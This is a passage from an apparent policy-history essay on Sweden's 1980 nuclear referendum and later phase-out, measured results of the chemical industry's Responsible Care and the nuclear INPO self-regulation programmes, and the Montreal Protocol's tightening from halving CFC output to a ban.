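| Reactors allowed | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| When nuclear power ends | As fast as jobs and prosperity allow | As fast as jobs and prosperity allow | Within ten years |
| Other promises | None | Energy saving, renewables, safety studies, public ownership of nuclear plants | Energy saving, renewables, stricter safety rules, no uranium mining |
| Main supporters | Conservatives | Social Democrats, Liberals | Centre Party, Left Party Communists, Christian Democrats |
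| Share of vote | 18.9% | 39.1% | 38.7% |

Another 3.3 per cent of voters cast blank ballots, and turnout was 75.6 per cent. The ballots for Lines 1 and 2 had the same text on the front, and neither gave an end date. Line 2's other promises were on the back, including a safety committee with local representatives at every plant. Under Line 3, the six reactors that were finished or under construction would never have been used.

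The parties chose these options. They began with two, a slow exit with twelve reactors and a quick one with six. But the Social Democrats did not want to share an option with the Conservatives. Their Norwegian sister party had campaigned on the same side as its own Conservatives in a 1972 referendum on Europe, and many of its voters had voted Conservative afterwards. So the Swedish party added clauses that the Conservatives could not accept. Holmberg and Hedberg add that both parties saw an advantage in having two pro-nuclear options against one anti-nuclear option. The Centre Party and the Left Party Communists voted against the three-option ballot in parliament and lost.

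Folkkampanjen, the anti-nuclear campaign organization, accuses the Social Democrats of adding the third option, Line 2, to split the vote for a quick stop. The accusation makes sense if Line 2 gave Social Democrats who disliked nuclear power a way to stay loyal to their party, although a second slow option would normally split the slow vote instead. There is some evidence that it did give them one. About three-quarters of the party's supporters voted for Line 2, and most of the voters who turned against nuclear power after the referendum were Social Democrats who had already opposed it in 1979 but had voted with their party.

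### What the 58 per cent voted for

Line 2 beat Line 3 by only 22,433 votes out of 4.8 million, and no option had a majority. The result looks quite different depending on which options one adds together:

| Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Should Sweden start six more reactors? | Lines 1 and 2: 58.0% | Line 3: 38.7% |
| Should nuclear power end eventually? | All three lines: 96.7% | No such option |
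| Should the government actively promote energy saving and renewables? | Lines 2 and 3: 77.8% | Not promised in Line 1: 18.9% |

Observers abroad mostly used the first grouping. Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* reported that 58 per cent had "voted yes". The CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memorandum for the US Treasury, concluded that voters had accepted as many as twelve reactors "by a wide margin". Abrahamson and Johansson called such reports erroneous. In their view, the Swedes had decided to build no more plants and to have none running within about 25 years.

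Both readings are partly correct, because anyone who voted for Line 1 or Line 2 voted to add six more reactors and phase out nuclear power later. Austria had asked its voters a simpler question in November 1978, whether to allow nuclear power. They rejected it by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, and the country's only nuclear power plant, already finished, never opened.

Sweden's referendum might have had the same result with a yes-or-no question. Opinion was about evenly divided in the autumn of 1979 and then moved towards nuclear power as the parties campaigned. About 80 per cent of the people who changed their minds between the 1979 election and the referendum moved to their own party's position.

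### An end date that suited the new reactors

In June 1980 parliament decided that the last reactor should close by 2010. Every party except the Conservatives accepted the date. Lofstedt notes that it roughly matched the newest reactors' expected lifetime of 25 years, and that the owners could write off all their reactors over the same period. The last two started up in 1985, so their 25 years would end in 2010. In theory, the owners could complete the building programme, run the reactors for their planned life and meet the deadline without losing any capital.

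Line 3 would have allowed six reactors to run for at most ten years, a maximum of 60 reactor-years. The phase-out plan that parliament adopted allowed twelve reactors, with the new ones starting between 1980 and 1985 and all of them closing at the end of 2010, for a total of about 350 reactor-years. It therefore allowed nearly six times as much nuclear power as Line 3.

A distant end date can make it easier to expand a technology. Opponents get a promise that the technology will end, but the difficult job of ending it is left to politicians who may not have made that promise. In the meantime, people come to depend on what the technology produces.

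Line 2's supporters had promised to prevent direct electric heating in new permanent homes. But the power companies promoted it to secure a market for the last two reactors, and in 1984 the government cut the tax on electricity. Household electricity use grew by about 5 per cent a year during the 1980s. By the mid-1980s nuclear power supplied nearly half of Sweden's electricity, and closing the reactors had become much harder than it would have been in 1980.

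### How the date disappeared

The Chernobyl accident in 1986 briefly strengthened the commitment. In 1988 Birgitta Dahl, the environment and energy minister, announced that two reactors would close by 1996. The following year the trade union leaders Stig Malm and Rune Molin warned that an early phase-out would eliminate jobs and at least double electricity prices. In January 1990 Molin replaced Dahl as energy minister, and the faster timetable was abandoned.

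In 1991 three parties agreed to keep 2010 as the deadline for the phase-out, but not to start closing reactors until renewable electricity was available at reasonable prices. In 1997 another group of parties agreed to close the two reactors at Barsebäck, near Copenhagen, and to drop the deadline. Holmberg and Hedberg observe that few people noticed at the time that the deadline had been dropped. A government could now point to the two closures and say that the phase-out had begun, although there was no longer a date for completing it.

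Six of the twelve reactors have closed:

| Reactor | Stopped for good | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Barsebäck 1 | 1999 | Political decision |
| Barsebäck 2 | 2005 | Political decision |
| Oskarshamn 2 | 2013 | Cost |
| Oskarshamn 1 | 2017 | Cost |
| Ringhals 2 | 2019 | Cost |
| Ringhals 1 | 2020 | Cost |

Politics also played a part in the last four closures. The owners announced them in 2015, when electricity was cheap and new safety rules would soon have required expensive upgrades. The owners were also paying a special tax on nuclear capacity of about 7 öre per kilowatt-hour, when wholesale electricity sold for about 20 öre. In 2016 five parties agreed to abolish the tax, but the owners closed the four reactors anyway.

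By then parliament had repealed the phase-out. In 2010, the year nuclear power was supposed to end, it voted to let companies replace old reactors with up to ten new ones. The Centre Party supported this, and the Social Democrats, who had wanted twelve reactors in 1980, voted against it. Parliament removed the limit of ten from the start of 2024.

The state is now trying to restart reactor construction. World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026) reports that the government decided in June 2026 to take 60 per cent of the company, which plans three reactors near Ringhals. If the European Commission approves, the state will offer loans and price guarantees. It may also put in up to 34.3 billion kronor during construction. The company hopes to start the first reactor in the mid-2030s. The same month, according to Regeringskansliet's *Utredning föreslår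 ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas* (2026), an official inquiry proposed compensation for nuclear plants closed by political decisions. This would make another phase-out more expensive.

On 29 November 2026 the Centre Party, once the largest party behind Line 3, agreed to join a government whose programme states that "the planned expansion of new nuclear power will continue". Cunnane (2026) reports in *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* that the party had promised during the election campaign to support the Social Democrats instead.

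Germany did close all its reactors, the last three in April 2023. In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that banned new plants and limited how much more electricity each existing reactor could produce. Angela Merkel's government raised those limits in 2010, but reversed course after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Parliament then shut eight reactors at once and gave each of the other nine a closing date. A German reactor would therefore lose its right to operate unless parliament changed the law, whereas a Swedish reactor could keep running unless a government acted to close it. Germany also had an anti-nuclear party in government when it wrote the first law, and most of the opposition supported the exit in 2011. Unlike Sweden in 1980, it had no new reactors waiting to start. But the German commitment could also be broken, and without Fukushima many of the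 reactors would probably have run into the 2030s.

### Whether Sweden was right to keep its reactors

Many Swedes may have wanted the slow exit they voted for. A campaign leaflet, *Därför linje 2* (1980), argued for using nuclear power for another 20 to 25 years to save jobs, reduce dependence on oil and avoid wasting the money already spent. Its readers had no reason to expect the reactors to close soon. Voters also seem to have wanted the later change of course, since in surveys from 1985 onwards they consistently favoured nuclear power more than their members of parliament did.

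Nuclear power helped Sweden rely less on oil. NTI's *Sweden reverses nuclear phase out* reports that oil fell from 71 to 29 per cent of the energy supply between 1973 and 1997, while nuclear power rose from 1 to 37 per cent. Energy saving and wood fuels also replaced oil. Nuclear power produced very little carbon dioxide, and Sweden has had some of the cleanest electricity in Europe ever since.

Nuclear power is also much safer than burning coal. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that air pollution from European coal power killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, while nuclear power killed fewer than 0.1. Swedish reactors produced about 70 terawatt-hours a year in the early 1990s. If Sweden had left nuclear power quickly and replaced a tenth of that output with coal power, the coal would have caused about 175 deaths a year. Nobody knows how much coal Sweden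 would have burned, since Line 3's supporters wanted energy saving and renewables instead, and fewer homes would have used electric heating without cheap nuclear power.

Keeping the reactors was probably the better choice, mostly because of climate change. In the 1980 campaign, politicians talked much more about oil and jobs.

Opponents wanted Sweden to leave six reactors unused and close the other six within ten years. Instead, they got twelve working reactors, a distant closing date that parliament later dropped, and promises about safety and local committees. Their demand was absorbed, even if the result turned out well. They had more success with their other aim, which was to stop the power companies' much larger programme. *Peoples' movements and protests*, a history sympathetic to the campaign, points out that by the time of the vote no party dared to defend that programme.

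### The five questions

Sweden's nuclear capacity rose after the referendum, from less than 4 gigawatts in 1980 to more than 9 in 1985. No company has built a reactor beyond the first twelve. Sweden has six working reactors today, as it did in 1980, but today's are larger and can produce nearly twice as much.

The policy closed the Barsebäck plant, whose private owner, Sydkraft, wanted to keep it running and fought the closure in court. The limit of twelve reactors also ruled out the companies' plan for 25 gigawatts, though they might have abandoned much of it anyway. The CIA already expected Sweden to have more generating capacity than it needed.

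The referendum was advisory, so parliament could keep, reinterpret or abandon the result by an ordinary vote. The government could force a reactor to close, as it did at Barsebäck, but had to compensate the owner.

The commitment tightened after Chernobyl, and in 1987 parliament made it illegal even to prepare plans for a new reactor. The commitment was loosened in 1991 and 1997, and parliament abolished it in 2010.

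Sweden loosened the phase-out mainly because of concerns about electricity prices, jobs and industrial competitiveness. Chernobyl, the most important new evidence about reactor accidents, was a reason not to loosen it. Growing evidence about climate change later strengthened the case for keeping the reactors by showing that the alternatives were more dangerous than people had thought, but it did not show that nuclear power was safer.

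## Chemical plants and nuclear reactors: two voluntary safety programmes measured

The Three Mile Island accident, which led Sweden to hold its referendum, also led American power companies to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. A decade later the American chemical industry started its own safety programme, Responsible Care. Both industries tried to police themselves after a disaster, and there are figures on the toxic emissions and serious accidents at chemical plants that followed, and on emergency shutdowns at reactors.

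### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Few Americans wanted the chemical industry shut down, but many lost trust in it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. A careless company's accidents therefore hurt the reputation of careful companies, which could do little about it alone.

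The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the country's chemicals, responded with Responsible Care, which they ratified in October 1989. Companies had to adopt the programme to stay in the association. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as emergency planning, waste and process safety.

The codes covered procedures and set no limits on pollution. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so in theory a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but never had. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited how far competitors could punish one another.

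Such a programme might still work, because executives may feel ashamed to report poor progress to their peers and companies can learn from each other at meetings. But a company might also join to improve its reputation and change very little.

### Whether members cleaned up faster

King and Lenox could test this because a law that Congress passed in 1986, partly in response to Bhopal, required manufacturers to report how much of each listed toxic chemical every plant released. The researchers used reports from 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry, they then estimated the expected emissions of a plant with a given number of employees and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

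Companies that polluted heavily for their size and sector were more likely to be members. From 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Improvement sped up after the programme began, but not mainly because of members. In one comparison, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members.

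When King and Lenox compared the same firms before and after they joined or left, they found no significant difference, but this test was weak because few firms changed status. The number of employees is also only a rough guide to how much a plant produces, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly than others. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not greatly reduce pollution, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

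In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for companies choosing whether to join by predicting membership from the circumstances of a company's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining then costs less for the whole company, including a plant in Louisiana without such pressure. They can then attribute a change in Louisiana to membership, as long as know-how from New Jersey does not spread there. Using 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and in some versions of the analysis a rise of 7 to 9 per cent in toxic air pollution. Their final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and put the increase in total toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9 per cent. The figure depends on the method, but neither version found a benefit on average.

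### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a more encouraging result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*. They studied 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that had killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members tended to be larger companies in dirtier branches of the industry. After adjusting for such differences and for companies' choice to join, the researchers estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent.

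That estimate is probably too high. It is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the programme had no significant effect on fatal accidents. The estimate also implies that member plants would otherwise have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at non-member plants. For the accidents most closely related to the codes, the implied rate is 6.70, which is impossible because these accidents are a subset of the total. A simpler method, which matched member plants with similar non-members, gave a smaller and more believable reduction of about 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

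Finger and Gamper-Rabindran plausibly explain why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Preventing accidents saves companies money on lawsuits and insurance, and workers want to prevent them too. Much of the work is getting managers to pay attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and companies gained little by cutting several of the chemicals because the law left them unregulated.

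### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would certify every member. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the association's Terry Yosie replied that the association had replaced the old codes with a modernized system. King, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, cites a federal report that credited the research with directly helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

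Third-party certification began in 2005, and researchers have found no sign that it helped. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so this study could have missed a modest benefit.

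The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, but a company could have one and still pollute heavily, which is an example of decoupling between means and ends. Laws and regulations also came to cover more of Responsible Care's original activities, rising from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002, Vidovic and colleagues reported in a 2013 draft of their paper. By 2002, members and non-members therefore had to do many of the same things.

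### How close the Kemeny Commission came to a halt

After Three Mile Island, unlike after Bhopal, many Americans wanted the industry to stop growing, at least for a while. A poll reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Key Legislators Criticize Nuclear Panel's Findings* (1979) found a majority in favour of halting nuclear plant construction until public safety could be assured. President Carter had appointed a twelve-member commission, led by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to investigate the accident.

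The commission considered three proposals for a temporary halt to construction permits. The one it discussed at length would have stopped new permits until the investigations were complete and the president and Congress had time to consider the recommendations. Six members voted for it, one short of the seven votes it needed, while four voted against and two abstained (Kemeny 1979, *Supplemental Views*). Eight of the twelve members supported at least one of the three proposals, but they could not agree on the conditions for a halt.

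Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, gave a different count. In a statement printed in the U.S. Congress's *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), he wrote that the commission had "repudiated the issue by a vote of 8 to 4". He may have been counting the votes on a stronger version of the main proposal, which only four members supported.

Congress also refused to impose a halt. The Senate voted down a six-month stop to construction permits by 57 to 34 before the commission reported, and the House voted down another by 254 to 135 afterwards, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Power* (1979) and *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979). But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, had stopped licensing new plants on its own authority. In November 1979 it said the freeze would last at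 least another six months, according to Time's *Nuclear Freeze*. Zboyovsky (1979), a company president, was already using the industry's own safety programme to argue against a halt, complaining to the NRC that the freeze ignored the industry's "self-imposed actions". Licensing resumed in 1980.

### Inspection by colleagues

The power companies founded INPO before the Kemeny Commission published its advice. The commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, published in October 1979, called INPO "recently created". The commissioners wrote that government rules could not guarantee safety and that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence".

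Every company that operated a reactor joined INPO. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants visits each plant. The team spends days watching operators and maintenance crews at work, then presents its findings to the company's senior executives and gives the plant a rating. At a closed annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives how one another's plants had scored. The public does not see the reports or the ratings.

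The ratings also affect what companies pay for insurance. In 1980 the companies set up a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, to cover the cost of replacement electricity while a damaged reactor was out of use. It required them to belong to INPO and considered the ratings when setting premiums. Since 1975 federal law had also made reactor owners share the cost if an accident at any plant caused more harm to the public than private insurance would cover. Each could owe up to $5 million per reactor, and Congress raised that limit to $63 million in 1988.

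The best-known study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the risk that nuclear companies shared, since another serious accident anywhere might have closed the whole industry. Rees judged INPO highly successful but did not think peer pressure was enough by itself. He called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase that King and Lenox quote.

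### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two working reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and INPO warned it for more than two years with little effect. According to INPO's chronology, inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's two most senior executives. A year later they found performance still declining. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert reports that in January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman, J. Lee Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low".

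The NRC had penalized the company three times in 1983 and 1984, and in June 1986 it reported that managers were not doing enough to improve operations. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* notes that managers had known about the sleeping and tolerated it.

INPO's opinion now carried more weight, because Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart, and the NRC considered INPO's concerns when it reviewed the company's plan. In the company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, Everett told employees that a change of culture "must start at the very top". Three Mile Island Alert quotes Pate as calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". In early 1988 the company's president resigned and Everett retired.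 The first reactor restarted in 1989.

INPO had found the problem early and described it accurately, but for 27 months it could not make the company fix it. INPO had been inspecting plants for years by then, yet an NRC list from about that time names nine reactors at five sites, including Peach Bottom, that were shut down after their performance had deteriorated and could not restart without the NRC's approval.

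### Safer reactors, and the possible reasons

American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times per year of operation, usually because equipment had failed or someone had made a mistake. By 1990 the figure was below two, and by 2000 it was below one. Workers' combined radiation dose per reactor fell by more than four-fifths between 1980 and 2000. Reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000.

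INPO has better results than Responsible Care, but the evidence that it caused them is weaker. Every American reactor operator belonged to INPO, so researchers had no comparison group, and nobody knows how much INPO contributed to the results. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, which is partly why Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study that programme.

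The NRC was also demanding more. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes much of the improvement to protesters and the stricter regulation that followed the accident. Operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Companies also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since a stopped reactor earns nothing. In 2012 the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership were associated with a 10 per cent rise in reactors' operating performance. That helps explain the gains in output around 2000, but not the fall in automatic shutdowns during the 1980s, which INPO and the NRC more likely caused.

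INPO may also have made the regulator less active. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), by a watchdog group, quotes a senior NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". INPO and the NRC still work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. Because INPO keeps its ratings secret, outsiders cannot easily check whether the NRC's confidence in it is justified. But plant staff may also speak more openly to colleagues whose reports will not be made public.

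### Why INPO had more force

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked members | Mainly the members themselves | INPO staff and people from other plants |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Embarrassment before other chief executives, dearer insurance |
| Cost of one member's accident to the others | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation, shared insurance losses, stricter rules |
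| Regulator | Enforced the law separately from the programme | Knew of INPO's concerns and could close a plant |

King and Lenox concluded that an industry may need "informed outsiders" who can both discover and punish poor performance. They also pointed out that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care and that government regulation limited competition among INPO's members. Most power companies had local monopolies, so they could share safety information without helping a rival.

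It is hard to say which of these differences mattered most, because INPO had all of them at once. Researchers have been able to test only certification nearly on its own, after Responsible Care added it in 2005, and it had no measurable effect. Inspection probably does little unless somebody has to act on the findings, and the NRC's order at Peach Bottom fits that view. The same concern applies to the evaluators placed inside AI companies.

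The contrast between accidents and pollution under Responsible Care suggests that companies' self-interest also matters a great deal. INPO worked on problems that were expensive for its members and could have ruined all of them. It is much harder to make a voluntary programme work when companies save money by ignoring the danger and outsiders bear the harm.

### The five questions

Nobody seriously demanded a halt to the chemical industry, and it kept growing. The demand for a halt to new nuclear plants won a temporary freeze on licences, then gave way to stricter regulation and INPO's inspections. The number of licensed reactors in the United States rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990. But new orders had already stopped before INPO existed, and for three decades no company ordered a reactor that it went on to complete, mainly because of high costs and slower growth in demand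 for electricity.

The studies of Responsible Care do not identify any project that the programme stopped. INPO could not close Peach Bottom, but it helped keep the plant closed until the company changed its management.

Chemical companies controlled Responsible Care through their association, and INPO also belongs to the industry it inspects. INPO's advantage was that the insurer could charge a badly run plant more, and the NRC could shut it down.

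Both programmes became stricter. Responsible Care added voluntary peer reviews in 1996 and compulsory outside audits in 2005. INPO began accrediting training programmes in the 1980s, after Carter called on the industry to improve operator training.

The industries acted on evidence from two accidents, but also because they feared public hostility and stricter laws. Later changes to Responsible Care came more from lost credibility than from any new discovery about chemicals.

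## Ozone: a partial limit that became a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, which it had sold for decades, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production. The case is a good test of whether a framework always weakens the demand behind it, because the outcome was close to what campaigners had first asked for.

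### From a hypothesis to a ban on spray cans

Researchers at General Motors discovered CFCs in the 1920s. The chemicals were cheap and did not burn, corrode metal or poison people, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, blow foam, clean electronic parts and push the contents out of spray cans.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that the stability of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) made them a threat to the ozone layer. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. A free oxygen atom then pulls the captured one away, and the chlorine can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone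 molecules, which lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Rowland and Molina soon called for a complete ban on releasing CFCs. In 1975 a federal task force recommended restrictions if a National Academy of Sciences study confirmed the danger, and Oregon banned CFC spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that companies moved faster than the federal government. Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced in 1975 that it would drop CFC propellants, and other companies followed. In 1978 federal agencies banned nearly all CFC aerosols.

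The ban covered the largest use of CFCs but did not limit total use. World production stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983, when growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam brought it back to that level. European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans because most of their governments had not followed the American ban, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market as a result.

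### The industry's case for waiting

DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont and other companies put $3–5 million into university research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. The company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

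In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed extending the controls to other uses and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped other producers and users set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against this. Kevin Fay, who later directed the group, told Congress that in 1980 its members thought "rigorous scientific analysis would eventually disprove" the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, according to the American Institute of Physics.

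The industry's argument seemed reasonable. As DuPont later summarized it in a position statement, there was time to do the research first because the theory predicted only gradual damage and total production was not growing. For a few years the research seemed to favour the industry. The National Academy had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 per cent, but its reports of the early 1980s suggested 2–4 per cent. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. A critic in 1983 could fairly have said that the demand for a ban had produced only a rule about spray cans.

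The lower estimate came from computer models that left out chemical reactions on the icy clouds that form over the poles in winter. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen about 40 per cent below its 1960s level, a drop no model had predicted. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator on ozone, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that satellites had missed the ozone hole because their computers rejected such low readings as errors.

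### What governments agreed in 1987

After a review in June 1986, DuPont's scientists concluded that growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. In September the Alliance and then DuPont publicly supported a worldwide limit. DuPont said that models predicted serious depletion if emissions reached three to five times their current level. If emissions grew 3 per cent a year, they would triple in about 37 years.

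The European Community led the opposition to strict controls. Benedick recalls that company executives served on member countries' delegations, and that his team came across an official instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Environmental groups and the EPA wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30.

On 16 September 1987 governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries had to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, and cut them by 20 per cent from July 1993 and by half from July 1998. They only had to freeze halons. Poorer countries that used little could wait ten years longer. The protocol also let some countries count unfinished factories toward their 1986 level if they completed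 them by the end of 1990.

The EPA had said in 1986 that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from building up. That implies natural processes removed about 15 tonnes for every 100 that people released. If people released half as much, 50 tonnes would enter the atmosphere and 15 would leave, so the total would still grow, by 35 tonnes instead of 85. The negotiators therefore had reason to know that their treaty would slow the damage without ending it.

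The treaty was a compromise by the test used in these cases, because it granted part of what campaigners wanted. It was also bold, since nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and measurements elsewhere showed no clear loss of ozone. Governments put a numerical limit on one industry's output in the same year that the Brundtland commission made sustainable development famous.

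### From half to nothing

The proof came about two weeks after the signing, when scientists who had flown instruments through the hole reported high levels of chlorine in the stratosphere. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3 per cent since 1969, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. DuPont announced its phase-out within days.

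Governments then rewrote the schedule twice:

| Meeting | Cuts in CFCs from the 1986 level | End of production |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 20% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | None |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |

These dates applied to rich countries and allowed exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Poorer countries had until 2010. Rich countries had to end halon production by 1994. At Copenhagen, governments also set limits on HCFCs, the less damaging chemicals that many companies were adopting as substitutes. Benedick says the list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from eight to more than 90.

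### Why the limit could tighten

The treaty limited tonnes of the chemicals themselves, so governments could raise the required cut from 50 to 100 per cent without reopening debate about the treaty's purpose. Responsible Care's promise of "ongoing reduction" contained no figure that anyone could later raise.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could also tighten its limits quickly. Most treaties bind a country to a change only after that country ratifies it, which can take years. For chemicals already on the Protocol's list, the parties try to agree on a new schedule by consensus and, if they fail, can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that meets certain further conditions. The new schedule then binds every party, including any that voted against it. The London cuts, agreed on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal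 Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). An amendment adopted at the same meeting added new chemicals and needed ratification, so it did not take effect until August 1992.

Governments had to base these adjustments on expert reviews of the science, economics and available technology, which the treaty required from 1990 and at least every four years after that. New findings therefore reached negotiators on a schedule, whether or not anyone was campaigning. Assessments like these also involved sceptics, and Fay testified that industry representatives came to accept the risk after taking part in an international one in 1986.

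Trade measures discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties, and later also products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, so a company could not escape the limits by moving its factory to a country outside the treaty and shipping the goods back.

Industrialized countries used more than 80 per cent of CFCs, so poorer countries had less reason to join a treaty about damage they had mostly not caused. "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution," an Indian diplomat told Benedick. At London the rich countries agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay to comply, and China and India joined the treaty within about two years. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, a little under half of it unspent money from earlier years.

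### Science or profit at DuPont?

DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody raised the financial effects the week the company decided to give up CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on money and politics. The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, because the aerosol ban left American factories with too much capacity. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and were hard to make, which kept out small competitors. CFCs also made up so little of a refrigerator's cost that buyers would hardly notice the higher price.

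No customer would pay the higher price of substitutes while CFCs remained on sale. DuPont had published a list of possible substitutes in 1980, and in 1986 it said they could be on the market in about five years if somebody provided an incentive. A worldwide limit provided that incentive. It also spared DuPont another American rule that would not apply to its European rivals.

The dates suggest that both explanations are partly right. DuPont had a commercial interest in substitutes for years without asking for controls, then acted in 1988 within days of the panel's report. It therefore seems to have moved when it did because of the science, and the prospect of a better business explains why it did not fight harder. Profit did not make DuPont a reliable supporter of controls, though, and it resisted limits on HCFCs, which it hoped would meet up to 40 per cent of future demand. Congress restricted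 them anyway.

Companies that had paid for the change then wanted everyone else to make it too. ACHR News' *Alliance urges continued support for Montreal Protocol* (2002) reported that the Alliance, by then renamed, was urging the Bush administration and other governments to stick to the phase-out.

### The ozone layer now

World consumption of CFCs, weighted by the damage each kind does to the ozone layer, fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 35,000 in 2006. The Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

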